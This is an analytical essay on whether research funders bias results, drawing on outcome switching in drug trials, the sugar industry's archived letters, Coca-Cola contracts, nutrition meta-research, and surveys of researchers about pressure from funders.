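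In *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Joanna Le Noury, Jon Jureidini and colleagues reexamined the original data and previously confidential trial documents. They found that neither drug worked better than placebo and that both caused a clinically significant increase in harms, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Reanalysis of Antidepressant Trial Leads to Major Shake-up*. Three years earlier, SmithKline Beecham's successor, GSK, had been fined $3 billion, in part for fraudulently promoting paroxetine.

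Both teams had the same patients, doses and measurements, so their disagreement must come from analysis and reporting, not from the choice of drug or comparator. But the reanalysis was done by different people, who had picked the trial because they considered it misreported. The comparison is a bit like a many-analysts study with only two teams, each with a stake in the answer. To tell whether the sponsor changed the 2001 paper, we would need to know what the original team would have written under a public grant.

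### Do industry-funded trials switch more often?

The gabapentin trials and Study 329 show that company trials can be badly misreported. But outcome switching can explain the sponsorship effect only if it differs between industry-funded and other trials.

*Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies, nine of which compared funders. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled a larger set of studies. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined trials at German university hospitals. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the earliest version of each registry entry with the latest.

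| Source | Trials | Industry-funded trials compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 102 | Major changes in 55% of trials funded only by industry and 43% of the rest |
| Jones and colleagues | Nine studies | No significant difference in eight, fewer discrepancies in one |
| *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* | 2,623 | 0.61 to 0.91 times as likely to have a discrepancy |
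| Holst and colleagues, latest registry entry against paper | 292 | No significant difference |
| Holst and colleagues, changes within the registry | 1,746 | Changes in 47%, compared with 14% of the rest |
| Forbes and colleagues | 54 | Lower odds of a major change (odds ratio 0.2, interval 0.0 to 0.7) |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish difference is small enough to be chance, and the comparison group includes trials that had no defined primary outcome to change. Most of the studies in the 2015 review were small, with a median of 65 trials, so eight null results can't rule out a modest difference. The 2023 meta-analysis had more data and found fewer discrepancies in industry-funded trials. At the middle of its range, if 40 of every 100 other trials had a discrepancy, about 30 of every 100 industry-funded trials would. The ratio varies enough between fields that industry-funded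 trials could well have more discrepancies in some fields.

The German figure of 47% is in the opposite direction, but it measures something different, because Holst and colleagues counted any edit to the primary outcome in the registry, including added detail. They suggest that companies may keep their entries more up to date. Such updating could also explain some of industry's apparent consistency in the other results. If a sponsor edits its entry to match the paper, a reviewer who checks only the latest version will find no discrepancy. This was the case in 14% of the 292 trials that Holst and colleagues compared with the published papers.

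Forbes and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the earliest entry, and they still found fewer major changes in industry-funded trials. But only 18 of their trials had industry funding alone, and they did not adjust for other differences between the trials.

Registry comparisons leave out trials that were not properly registered in advance. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, a 2025 review of trials that ethics committees had approved, found that one in four trials without an industry sponsor had not been registered before enrolling patients, compared with 7.8% of industry trials. If investigators who skip registration also switch outcomes more often, the comparisons understate outcome switching in trials without an industry sponsor.

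More frequent outcome switching is unlikely to explain why companies' trials get better results. Lundh's Cochrane review, which used much cruder ratings, also found no difference in selective reporting.

### Which way the switches point

Companies could still gain more from each switch. Let s be the share of trials with a switched primary outcome. Let d be the share of switches that turn an unfavourable result into a favourable one, minus the share that do the reverse. Switching then raises the share of favourable trials by s × d, and it changes the gap between industry and other trials by

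$$s_{\text{industry}}\,d_{\text{industry}}-s_{\text{other}}\,d_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose that 30% of industry trials and 40% of other trials switch. If d is 0.2 for both, switching adds 6 points to the favourable share of industry trials and 8 points to that of other trials, which narrows the gap by 2 points. If d is 0.4 for industry trials and 0.1 for other trials, switching adds 12 points for industry trials and 4 for the others, which widens the gap by 8 points even though industry trials switch less often.

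Nobody seems to have measured d separately for each kind of funder. The 2023 meta-analysis estimates that 49 to 66% of discrepancies favour statistically significant results, but it doesn't divide them by funding. The share is higher in some samples, such as *Trial registration and selective outcome reporting in 585 clinical trials*, which covers drugs for nausea after surgery. In that sample, 12 of the 15 discrepancies that reviewers could assess favoured significance. But significance is a poor measure of what a sponsor wants, because a company usually hopes for a significant benefit and a non-significant difference in side effects.

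*Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues, 2015) came closest, with 13,238 trials. The odds of a significant primary outcome were 1.39 times as high with industry funding as with public funding, and 1.53 times as high if the registered outcome had changed after the trial ended. But 95% of the trials had some change, often perhaps only in wording. Ramagopalan and colleagues did not check whether the changed outcome was the significant one, or whether late changes helped industry trials more than others. A better study would record which treatment each switch favoured and compare the switches by funder. The gabapentin documents show this is possible when the results of dropped outcomes are available.

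### What the comparison can't show

A switch between protocol and paper means that someone departed from the plan after writing it. By then the sponsor had already chosen the drug, the dose and usually the investigators, so those choices alone can't explain the change. Switching is therefore better evidence of influence than a favourable result.

Outcome switching doesn't show that the sponsor influenced the paper, because investigators with public grants also want a striking result to publish, and they switch outcomes about as often or more often. Referees may also cause some of the changes. The *Annals* editors said that peer review sometimes leads to requests for outcomes that were not in the protocol.

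Other changes have good reasons. Chan and colleagues mention measurements that prove impractical and new evidence that discredits an outcome, and a few reports of sleep trials cited disruption from COVID-19. Readers could judge these reasons if authors gave them, but the papers mentioned the change for only two of the 161 German trials with a changed primary outcome. Reviewers may also be unable to get the protocol. Goldacre's team asked for one that a paper in *Annals* listed as available on request, and the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential.

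The method also misses any bias already in the protocol. A company that has designed a trial to favor its drug has less need to switch outcomes later, so industry's lower rate of discrepancies does not rule out considerable influence at the planning stage.

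## Sugar and soft-drink funding: archives and reviews of studies

Letters between a sponsor and the researchers it pays can show what happened before anyone wrote a protocol. The best-known letters in nutrition concern the Sugar Research Foundation, an American trade group, and a two-part review of diet and heart disease that Harvard nutritionists published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. Cristin Kearns, a dentist turned researcher, found the letters in a Harvard library and described them in a 2016 paper with Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz.

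### What the letters contain

The Foundation saw an opportunity in the low-fat diet as early as 1954, when its president gave a speech about increasing sugar's market share. In 1964 its research director, John Hickson, proposed that it fund studies to "refute our detractors", according to Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*. In July 1965, just after a medical journal published articles linking sucrose (table sugar) to heart disease, Hickson approached Mark Hegsted at Harvard. He agreed to pay Hegsted and Robert McGandy $6,500 (about $48,000 in 2016 dollars) to review the papers that found "some special metabolic peril in sucrose". Fredrick Stare, who ran their department and was the review's senior author, had recently joined the Foundation's advisory board.

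Hegsted asked Hickson for the articles, and Hickson sent at least five that threatened the industry. Hickson wrote that he would be "disappointed if this aspect is drowned out" by general discussion, and Hegsted assured him they would cover it as well as they could. In April 1966 Hegsted explained that the review was late because researchers in Iowa kept producing new evidence against sugar, and each time "we have to rework a section in rebuttal". Hickson read drafts, but it isn't clear whether he suggested changes. He told Hegsted that the final version was "quite what we had in mind".

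Glantz, Kearns and Schmidt's *Letter to the Editor* cites the review's conclusion that there was "no doubt" that changing fat and cholesterol intake was the only dietary step needed to prevent heart disease. The Harvard authors disclosed other industry funding but not the sugar money. The journal did not ask for disclosures until 1984.

Some retellings go beyond what is in the letters. *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, says the industry told the researchers which papers it was "unhappy with" and to "deal with them". Those words come from an interview in which Glantz summarized the correspondence, not from Hickson.

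### Had the Harvard scientists already made up their minds?

Johns and Oppenheimer, two historians of public health, objected in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018) that this account had misread the order of events. They pointed to a study, funded by the dairy industry, that Hegsted's group had just completed. According to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), the study found that saturated fat raised cholesterol and that sugar had little effect. This result dismayed the dairy industry. The sugar industry later learned of the findings and paid the same scientists to review the literature and develop their theory. On Johns and Oppenheimer's account, Hegsted resembles Morganroth, whose methods suited the makers of heart drugs before they paid him.

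Johns and Oppenheimer also argued that such funding was normal. Food companies supported both sides of the debate, and nobody had to disclose it. The American Heart Association had already advised people to eat less saturated fat, while the case against sugar was much less developed. *Fat, Sugar, Whole Grains and Heart Disease* describes John Yudkin, the leading critic of sugar, as having weak evidence. Walter Willett, who knew Hegsted and held a Harvard professorship named after Stare, told a reporter he would agree with most of the review's interpretations.

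Hegsted may deserve less blame because such funding was normal, but the money could still have affected his review. Money on both sides does not necessarily cancel out, either. Slate Star Codex's *Some Context For That NYT Sugar Article* (2016) notes that the National Dairy Council supported a meta-analysis that found saturated fat did not raise the risk of heart disease. The dairy industry had earlier paid for Hegsted's evidence against saturated fat, so a sponsor does not always get the result it wants.

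In reply, Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) said in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* that the review had applied a double standard. Glantz had explained earlier that it dismissed whole classes of evidence against sugar but did not hold the studies that implicated fat to the same test. Kearns and her colleagues said that Hegsted's beliefs, and his findings against the meat and dairy industries, therefore had "no bearing" on whether this review was biased. They also denied having concluded that the review shaped dietary policy. Johns and Oppenheimer, in a response published with the letter, quoted interviews in which members of the team had said roughly that. Johns and Oppenheimer were right, since Glantz had told a reporter that the review delayed a scientific consensus on sugar by decades.

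Their more important point was that Kearns and her colleagues had "presented no evidence" that the review would have been different without the sugar money. Y(0), the review as it would have been without that money, is again missing. A double standard shows that the review favored sugar, but a sincere believer in the fat hypothesis could easily have applied one without being paid. Kearns and colleagues are right that sincere belief doesn't make a lopsided review fair. But Hegsted's existing beliefs are some of the most relevant evidence on whether money made it lopsided.

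The historians' evidence also has a weakness. Hegsted had published results that a sponsor disliked, and according to Willett, Hegsted later lost a government job for standing up to the beef industry. But in both cases he was defending his own view of fat. The sugar industry wanted him to express a view he already held, so his record doesn't show how he would have responded if encouraged to express it more strongly.

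Stare's earlier opinions are also a poor baseline. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* traces undisclosed sugar funding of Stare, and of Ancel Keys, the best-known advocate of the fat hypothesis, back to 1944. Some of the money that reached Stare's group was for research on tooth decay. It may have had no effect on his views on heart disease, but we can't assume that his views in 1965 were independent of sugar funding.

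The letters show that the Foundation selected researchers whose findings it liked and that it affected the review's subject and emphasis. The review might not have existed without the Foundation, but it is unclear whether the Foundation changed the conclusion about sugar. Hegsted's remark about rebuttals suggests that he expected to reject the Iowa group's papers before he had read them. He may have expected this because of what he already believed, because he thought he had been hired to do it, or both. The missing disclosure looks suspicious because the authors named other companies, but they might have hidden the payment even if it had changed nothing.

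Anything Hegsted said about the same sugar studies before July 1965, perhaps in lectures or referee reports, would be better evidence. If he had already dismissed them on the same grounds, the case for selection would be strong, whereas if he had taken them more seriously, the case for influence would be strong. Successive drafts with Hickson's comments would also help. Without either, someone could collect 1960s reviews by other believers in the fat hypothesis who had no sugar-industry funding, hide the authors and funders, and ask readers to rate how evenly each review treated the evidence on fat and sugar. If the unfunded reviews were as uneven as Hegsted's, the funding would explain little of the unevenness in his.

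### The rat study that ended early

The Foundation's next project is better evidence of a publication filter. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) reconstructs the project, known as Project 259, from internal reports. The project was meant to find out whether gut bacteria explain why sugar and starch affect blood fats differently. The Foundation gave W.F.R. Pover, at the University of Birmingham in England, $29,304 between June 1968 and September 1970. It chose to use rats, although the Harvard review had concluded that animal studies were of little value for judging sugar's effect on the heart.

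Pover raised rats without gut bacteria and fed them a high-sugar diet. In August 1970 he reported that their triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, had fallen sharply compared with those of rats on a basic diet. He then planned to expose the same rats to bacteria and feed them sugar again. He thought a rise in their triglycerides would prove that bacteria played a part. In an earlier preliminary experiment, sugar-fed rats had less of a certain enzyme inhibitor in their urine. Other researchers had linked high levels of the enzyme to bladder cancer.

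Pover needed about 12 more weeks of funding. In September, Hickson rated the project's value to the industry as "nil", and the Foundation did not extend the grant. Kearns and colleagues found no published results. They argue that the Foundation expected the results to go unpublished, since it knew that Pover had no other funder.

That is plausible, especially as the Foundation treated the findings in its reports as real biological differences between sugar and starch. But the project had also run late because equipment was delayed, and it had already received one extension. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why Pover never published; he may have failed to find money, or finished the work and found it unpublishable. The evidence on cancer was weak, since it concerned an enzyme inhibitor, not tumours.

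Nothing in the account suggests that the Foundation changed what Pover reported, but it stopped funding him before he had finished. This kind of selection is harder to detect than an unpublished trial, because a register of completed studies and their results would not include the project. The formula for the published share in the first section also leaves out such projects, because it starts from finished studies.

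### What Coca-Cola's contracts allowed

A contract can give a sponsor similar powers. For *Always Read the Small Print* (2019), Steele, Ruskin and colleagues used freedom of information requests to obtain 87,013 pages of documents. These included five research agreements between Coca-Cola and public institutions in the United States and Canada. The agreements let the company review work before publication and control study data, the disclosure of results and the acknowledgement of its funding. Some barred researchers from publishing until the company had approved their final report, and some let it end a study early without giving a reason.

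Steele and colleagues found no evidence in the emails they received that Coca-Cola had used these powers to block an unfavourable paper. The company might not have needed to, because a researcher who knows it must approve the report may soften the report before sending it, leaving no refusal on record. The documents also show that some researchers persuaded the company to remove restrictive clauses, so a standard contract is only a guide to what a particular researcher accepted. Five agreements are also too few to show what is typical. Journals could ask authors to attach the agreement, as Steele and colleagues recommend, and readers would learn more from it than from the funder's name.

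### Counting favourable studies

Archives and contracts cover a few cases. Four quantitative reviews looked for a sponsorship effect across many nutrition studies.

For *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (2007), Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues collected 206 articles about soft drinks, juice and milk from 1999 to 2003. Two of the researchers classified the conclusions without knowing the funders, and a third classified the funders without knowing the conclusions. The main analysis compared 24 articles funded entirely by industry with 52 that had no industry funding.

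The next two papers examined reviews instead of original studies. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) examined 17 systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. It counted 18 conclusions because one review reached different conclusions for adults and children. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) examined 31 reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight. *Association of industry sponsorship with outcomes of nutrition studies* (Chartres, Fabbri and Bero, 2016) pooled earlier comparisons across nutrition research.

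| Source | What was counted | Industry funding or ties | Others | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser and colleagues | Favourable against unfavourable conclusions | – | – | Odds ratio 7.61 (1.27 to 45.73) |
| Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues | Conclusions that found no clear link with weight gain | 5 of 6 | 2 of 12 | Risk ratio 5.0 (1.29 to 19.34) |
| Mandrioli and colleagues | Favourable results | 3 of 4 | 1 of 23 | Risk ratio 17.25 (2.34 to 127.29) |
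| Mandrioli and colleagues | Favourable conclusions | 4 of 4 | 15 of 23 | Risk ratio 1.52 (1.14 to 2.06) |
| Chartres and colleagues | Favourable conclusions, pooled | – | – | Risk ratio 1.31 (0.99 to 1.72) |

The University of Sydney, where Chartres and colleagues worked, wrote in *Full extent of bias into food industry research remains unknown* (2016) that the results suggest but "cannot establish" that industry-sponsored studies favour the sponsor, because the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate of 1.31 is almost the same as the 1.34 that Lundh's Cochrane review found for conclusions in drug and device studies, but its confidence interval is wider and just includes 1. The nutrition result is therefore weaker evidence of an effect of about the same size, and it does not show that food research is less biased.

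### Why the ratios run from 1.3 to 17

Much of the spread in these ratios comes from how they are calculated. As with the Cochrane ratios, a risk ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of favourable studies in the comparison group. In Mandrioli's data, 65% of the reviews without industry funding had favourable conclusions, so the risk ratio for conclusions could not be much above 1.5, even though every review funded by the sweetener industry was favourable. Only 4% of the reviews without industry funding had favourable results, so the risk ratio for results could reach 17. Odds ratios have no such limit. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) gives the counts for Lesser's intervention studies, in which researchers gave people a drink or one of its components and measured the effect. None of the 16 studies funded only by industry reached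 an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the other 19. The risk ratio for avoiding an unfavourable conclusion is therefore about 1.6 (100% against 63%).

The groups are also small. One more favourable result among Mandrioli's 23 reviews without industry funding would have halved the ratio of 17. In Bes-Rastrollo's table, Forshee led two of the six reviews with a conflict of interest and Malik led two of the 11 without one, so the table probably counts each lead author's leaning twice.

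The reviewers also classified funders differently. Among the reviews Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues examined, the only one with a conflict of interest that linked sugary drinks to weight gain had support from the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which had no obvious reason to defend sugary drinks. If they had counted only funders with an interest in sugar or soft drinks, all five remaining conclusions would have suited the funder. Mandrioli and colleagues separated the sweetener industry from its competitors. All four reviews funded by the sugar or water industries reached conclusions unfavourable to artificial sweeteners, while all four funded by the sweetener industry reached favourable ones. If the funder made no difference, a split this complete among eight reviews would occur about one time in 35.

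Mandrioli and colleagues also searched for undeclared financial ties, and found them in 13 of the 31 reviews. Conclusions were favourable in 18 of the 22 reviews whose authors had a food-industry tie, and competitors had funded the other four. The original abstract listed four favourable conclusions among the nine reviews without such ties. In *Correction*, Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020) changed that number to one, which they had used in their calculations. Lesser and Bes-Rastrollo relied mainly on authors' declarations, and 95 of Lesser's 206 articles had no declared funding source. If industry paid for some of those, leaving them out could have made the gap look larger or smaller.

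### Results and conclusions

The coding of conclusions matters just as much. Both Bes-Rastrollo and Mandrioli counted "the evidence is inconclusive" as favourable to industry, which makes sense commercially because doubt about harm helps companies sell drinks. But a reviewer who demands strong proof before blaming any food is then also counted as favourable to industry, so some of the gap may come from different standards of proof.

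Mandrioli and colleagues coded results the opposite way. If the studies in a review gave mixed results, they counted the review's results as unfavourable, but if the review then concluded that the evidence was inconclusive, they counted its conclusion as favourable. A cautious summary of mixed evidence would therefore look like a mismatch. They found five reviews with unfavourable results and favourable conclusions, all by authors with industry ties, and they interpret such mismatches as positive "spin". Some may be spin, but the coding could have produced others. They could not agree on how to classify the results of 12 reviews because the reporting was too confused or incomplete.

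Reviews with and without industry funding can differ much less in their estimates than in their conclusions. In a meta-analysis with beverage-industry funding, Forshee and colleagues estimated that each extra serving of sugary drinks raised children's body mass index by 0.03 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.07), and described the association as near zero. Malik and colleagues, who had no such funding, estimated an increase of 0.06 in children (0.02 to 0.10) and concluded that sugary drinks promote weight gain. The two intervals overlap heavily, and both teams were summarising small estimates from similar studies.

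Systematic reviews of the same question resemble a many-analysts study because they draw on much the same literature. A company's choice of which product to study therefore can't explain why the reviewers it funds reach a different conclusion. But the review teams included quite different sets of studies, and stated criteria such as age group or publication date explained only part of that difference. Two reviews without conflicts of interest and one funded by the food industry also failed to search all the available literature.

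Sponsor selection is probably easier with reviews than with experiments. A company doesn't know how a trial will turn out when it commissions one, but before commissioning a review it can read what the author has already written about the evidence, as the sugar industry did with Hegsted. The large ratios for reviews are therefore compatible with strong influence, but also with sponsors choosing authors who already agreed with them. Three of the four sponsored reviews in Bes-Rastrollo's sample included a statement that the company had played no part in choosing or interpreting the studies. If that is true, direct interference is less likely, but the company may still have picked the authors for their views.

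Lesser and colleagues listed sponsor selection first among the possible causes. They noticed that every article funded entirely by industry concerned a product the funder had a commercial interest in. They still thought financial bias more worrying than personal belief, because scientists' opposing beliefs should cancel out over time, while a company's money always biases results in the same direction. But sponsors can keep beliefs from cancelling out by funding only the scientists on one side. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, that was enough to mislead the whole field.

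Rao's same-author comparison reduces this problem. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* reports that Rao found 3.2% more positive findings in industry-funded studies, and that research on grains accounted for most of the difference. A positive finding doesn't always suit the sponsor, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the ratios above. Still, the effect is small, which is a reason not to read a ratio of 5 or 17 as the amount by which money changes a researcher's results.

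### Red meat compared with what?

Recent research on meat suggests that the choice of comparison food could produce a gap between industry-funded and independent studies without any dishonest analysis. A diet study has to replace the food it tests with something else, and the replacement can determine the result. *Foods to Prevent Cardiometabolic Disease* describes a randomised trial in which red meat raised LDL cholesterol, the kind associated with heart disease, compared with the same amount of protein from non-meat sources. White meat raised it about as much. A beef producer who funds a comparison with chicken can therefore expect a reassuring result, while an equally accurate comparison with beans would probably make beef look worse.

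In *Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest on the effect of unprocessed red meat on cardiovascular disease risk*, López-Moreno, Fresán and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 clinical trials. Of the 15 without links to the meat industry, 11 reported unfavourable effects and four reported neutral ones. Of the 29 with links, six reported favourable effects and 23 reported neutral ones. The independent trials tended to compare red meat with plant foods, while the industry-linked trials tended to compare it with other animal foods or refined carbohydrates. The choice of comparator is also a problem in drug trials, but it may be harder to correct here because there is no agreed standard alternative to beef.

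Either the sponsor or the researchers could have chosen the different comparison diet. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, a 2026 review of 500 studies of meat and health, found 63 that declared meat-industry funding. Only three declared that the sponsor had taken an active part in the design or analysis. If the other 60 sponsors stayed out, the researchers picked the comparison themselves, and the industry may have funded them because they usually pick one that suits it. But a researcher can also choose chicken over beans because of who is paying, even if the sponsor never mentions it. Grant applications that the same researchers sent to public funders would help distinguish these explanations by showing what each researcher proposed to compare with beef when the meat industry wasn't paying.

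## What researchers say about pressure from funders

Archived letters show how one sponsor dealt with one researcher, usually decades ago. Several teams have surveyed researchers to find out how common pressure from funders is. The percentages they report range from 2% to 92%, largely because they asked about different things. Survey questions often don't separate feeling pressure from yielding to it, or pressure to change wording from pressure to change results.

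The best-known figure comes from *Scientists behaving badly*, in which Martinson, Anderson and de Vries (2005) asked American biomedical researchers about their own conduct over the previous three years. According to a news story, *Study Charts Science's Ethical Swamplands*, they mailed anonymous questionnaires to almost 8,000 people with grants from the National Institutes of Health, and 3,247 (about 41%) answered. Of these, 15.5% said they had changed "the design, methodology or results of a study" under "pressure from a funding source".

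That item counts only researchers who yielded to pressure, but it doesn't separate changed results from changed designs. In *Scientists Behaving Badly*, a letter in ASM News, S. Gaylen Bradley of Penn State University objected that public agencies often insist on particular methods, and that accepting scientific criticism is hardly misconduct. He was right that the 15.5% could include many such cases. Only 0.3% admitted falsifying data, but that figure doesn't measure how many changed a result for a funder either, because a researcher can change a result without falsifying data by choosing another model. Inside Higher Ed later reported the 15.5% as people who had changed a study's design, although the question also covered methods and results.

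A survey of lawyers' expert witnesses also combined requests and felt pressure in one question. As reported in Solicitors Journal's *Solicitors are placing pressure on experts to amend reports*, 55 of 186 expert witnesses said that they had been asked, or had felt pressed, to alter a report in a way that damaged their impartiality. The figure doesn't measure how many altered a report.

### One survey, several headline figures

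*Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group, 2014) surveyed British academics who had evaluated policies for government, and asked separately about funders' requests and researchers' responses to them. The group, made up of staff and students on an undergraduate course at the London School of Economics, emailed 357 academics and received 204 replies (57%).

The group asked whether, as the researchers finished their latest report, the department had requested "substantial changes to your findings", defined as changes affecting their interpretation or weight. A third said it had requested one or two, and 19% said more than two. Among those who received requests, 20% simply made the changes, 74% reached a compromise and 5% changed nothing. Multiplying these shares gives quite different headlines:

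| What is counted | Approximate share of all respondents |
|---|---|
| The department requested a substantial change | 52% |
| The researcher made at least some change in response | 49% |
| The researcher simply made the changes requested | 10% |
| The researcher received a request and changed nothing | 3% |

None of the rows gives the share of researchers whose results changed. A newspaper could use them to report that government pressures half of its researchers, or that one in ten does as the government asks. In written comments, most researchers who described such requests said they had agreed to cosmetic changes but refused substantive ones. Judging by these comments, some respondents probably counted requests about wording, even though the question was about substantial changes.

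Wording and results are also hard to separate. One department demanded extra figures, expecting them to make its programme look good, then wanted them removed from the whole report when they didn't. After days of emails and phone calls, they were removed only from the executive summary. A minister who reads only the summary gets a different result, even if the data haven't changed.

The group concluded that researchers mostly resisted, partly on the grounds that the requests did not seem to make reports more favourable. Reports supported government policy in 46% of cases without a request and 52% of cases that ended in compromise. Of the 13 researchers who made the requested changes in full, two produced supportive reports. But departments presumably request more changes when a draft is critical. If the drafts that led to compromise were originally less favourable than the others, the requests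 would have worked. We would need to see the original drafts to know whether this happened.

The link with the earliest stage, setting the research questions, was clearer. When the department set the questions, 50% of reports were supportive, compared with 23% when the researchers did. A department that gets a favourable report this way does not need to ask for changes to the draft.

### Counting people and counting episodes

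Morris and Clark (2013), in *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, surveyed a random sample of more than 2,500 people from the American Evaluation Association, whose members assess programmes and policies, and 37% responded. Of these, 42% said a key stakeholder had pressured them to misrepresent findings, usually to make the findings look better than the evaluator thought they were. Respondents thought the pressure led to misrepresentation in 16% of episodes.

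Of the respondents, 42% had felt pressure, but the 16% is the share of pressure episodes in which a report was misrepresented, so it doesn't show how many evaluators gave in. If each pressured evaluator had been through one episode, about 7% of all respondents would have seen a report misrepresented. With three episodes each, and the same independent risk every time, it would be about 17%. The true figure depends on how the episodes were distributed, and 70% of the pressured group had been through more than one. Evaluators also didn't always give in when a report was misrepresented, because stakeholders sometimes changed reports without the evaluator's consent.

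### Health trials and government funders

In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) asked each researcher about a single trial, to avoid counting several episodes over a career. They approached researchers behind 208 published trials of ways to improve diet, exercise, sexual health, smoking or substance use, and 104 replied. The questionnaire listed seven things a funder might have done and asked whether each had happened "not at all", "a little" or "substantially". Of the 98 who answered these questions, 18 (18%) reported at least one.

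This 18% includes both influence and the publication filter. The most common complaint, made by nine researchers, was that the funder had been reluctant to publish unfavourable findings. Six said the funder had asked them to alter their conclusions, three said it had asked them to leave out findings, and two reported changes to methods or analysis. These last three groups may overlap, so between 6 and 11 researchers reported pressure on the content of the study.

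McCrabb and colleagues did not ask whether researchers complied with funders' demands. Their questionnaire refers to "changes made to study methods", which suggests that the researcher yielded, but their results table describes a funder that "demanded changes", which leaves open whether the researcher made them.

Nine of the researchers who reported pressure were funded by government agencies whose main work isn't research, such as ministries and local councils (28% of researchers with that type of funding). Another five were funded by dedicated government research agencies (19%). Nobody funded by industry or a charity reported any pressure, but the sample was small, so this is weak evidence that companies and charities behave better. With ten trials and a true rate of 25%, for example, there would still be a 6% chance of no reports.

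Surveys of evaluators also suggest that companies aren't the only source of pressure. Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016) compares surveys from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In every survey, pressure came most often from the person who hired the evaluator. Public bodies and charities hire evaluators as well as companies do, but the comparison doesn't give a separate figure for charities.

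### Recent surveys

The 92% comes from *Interference in science* (2023), a survey of 741 environmental researchers in Canada, and is the share who reported some interference during their careers. The threshold was low because respondents counted as free of interference only if they ruled it out in five answers. Someone who neither agreed nor disagreed that they could speak freely to the media was therefore counted in the 92%. Several questions were also about the researcher's employer rather than a funder. In the same survey, 84% said they had never been asked for "undue modifications" to their work, and 9% had felt pressure to alter their conclusions, according to infonews.ca's *Scientists feel interference in research has lessened but still occurs*.

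Figures are also high when people give their opinion of researchers in general instead of describing their own experience. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University* surveyed 244 people in Ethiopia, and 85% thought that pressure from funders influences how responsibly people do research.

Recent American surveys mostly concern government policy. Ruediger and McCracken (2026), in *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, drew on 4,003 responses from autumn 2025 and asked about academic freedom, which is broader than a funder's wish for a particular finding. In a survey by CSTEPS, a research centre at Arizona State University, 55% of academic scientists reported editing keywords in research proposals. They made these edits before they had any results, and a scientist who changes a term but runs the same study has yielded to pressure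 without changing a finding.

Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* (2026) treats the recent American changes as self-censorship, which doesn't require a request from a funder. The LSE GV314 Group called this kind of relationship "docility", in which the researcher gives in without pressure from the funder. The group quotes a housing researcher who, unlike most people, had noticed the effect on himself. He said that years of dealing with funders had made him "intuitively oriented to producing satisfied funders".

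### Errors in both directions

Researchers have good reasons to under-report pressure from funders. Few people want to admit misconduct, and academics' reputations depend on appearing independent. *How governments influence public health research*, a literature review, adds that those who work on commission may keep quiet for fear of losing contracts. McCrabb and colleagues also found their researchers through published trials, so they could not reach those whose funder had suppressed a trial completely.

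Researchers may also object to open pressure while accepting less obvious ways of getting the same result. *Are academic scientists honest?* (Byrnes, 2026) criticises a European poll that gave 634 researchers scenarios, including one in which a funder asks for changed results. They reliably rejected the worst option in each scenario. But Byrnes reports that in another scenario, where a finding depended on removing a control variable, a significant number would remove it and look for scientific arguments afterwards. The answers were hypothetical and Byrnes is hostile to the poll, but a researcher who did this for a sponsor could honestly deny having changed any results under pressure.

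Researchers' accounts of pressure from funders don't capture unconscious influence at all. Most of the forensic experts in Murrie's project thought they were free of allegiance, and there's no reason to expect researchers to be better at detecting their own.

Other errors push the figures up. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey about interference. The Canadian team sent 37,494 emails and also recruited through scientific societies, but had only 741 respondents, so at most 2% of those emailed took part. The survey behind the American Society of Naturalists' *A technical report on the impacts of federal policies* (2026), which includes complaints of censorship, went to tens of thousands of people and had almost 1,000 respondents. McCrabb and colleagues calculated that their rate would be 9% if none of their non-respondents had experienced suppression and 59% if all of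 them had.

A researcher may also remember a justified correction as pressure. Suppose a department points out that an evaluator has counted people who never joined a scheme as failures of the scheme. Correcting the mistake makes the scheme look better, which suits the department, but the new figure is right. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019) warns that some evaluators may see any pressure to change a report as an attack on their independence.

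Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2022), in *Don't you forget about me*, describe an earlier Swiss survey in which clients were often unaware that evaluators felt pressured to change results. Their own survey, of American clients, tried to separate constructive from destructive influence. They collected more than 55,000 email addresses but ended with 62 usable cases, so the results are exploratory. Clients who were dissatisfied with an evaluation made more attempts at influence that might be destructive. But a client can be dissatisfied because the work is bad, and self-reports from either side can't show who was right about the findings.

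### What surveys add

Despite these errors, researchers can say in a survey who asked for a change and at what stage, which the other designs mostly cannot establish. Comparing a protocol with a paper, for example, can show only that an outcome changed. One British academic described civil servants replacing the whole case-study sample, so that it was more likely to include people sympathetic to the policy. Another said that a department had refused to allow a realistic control group. A reader of the finished report would not know who had chosen the sample or the comparison.

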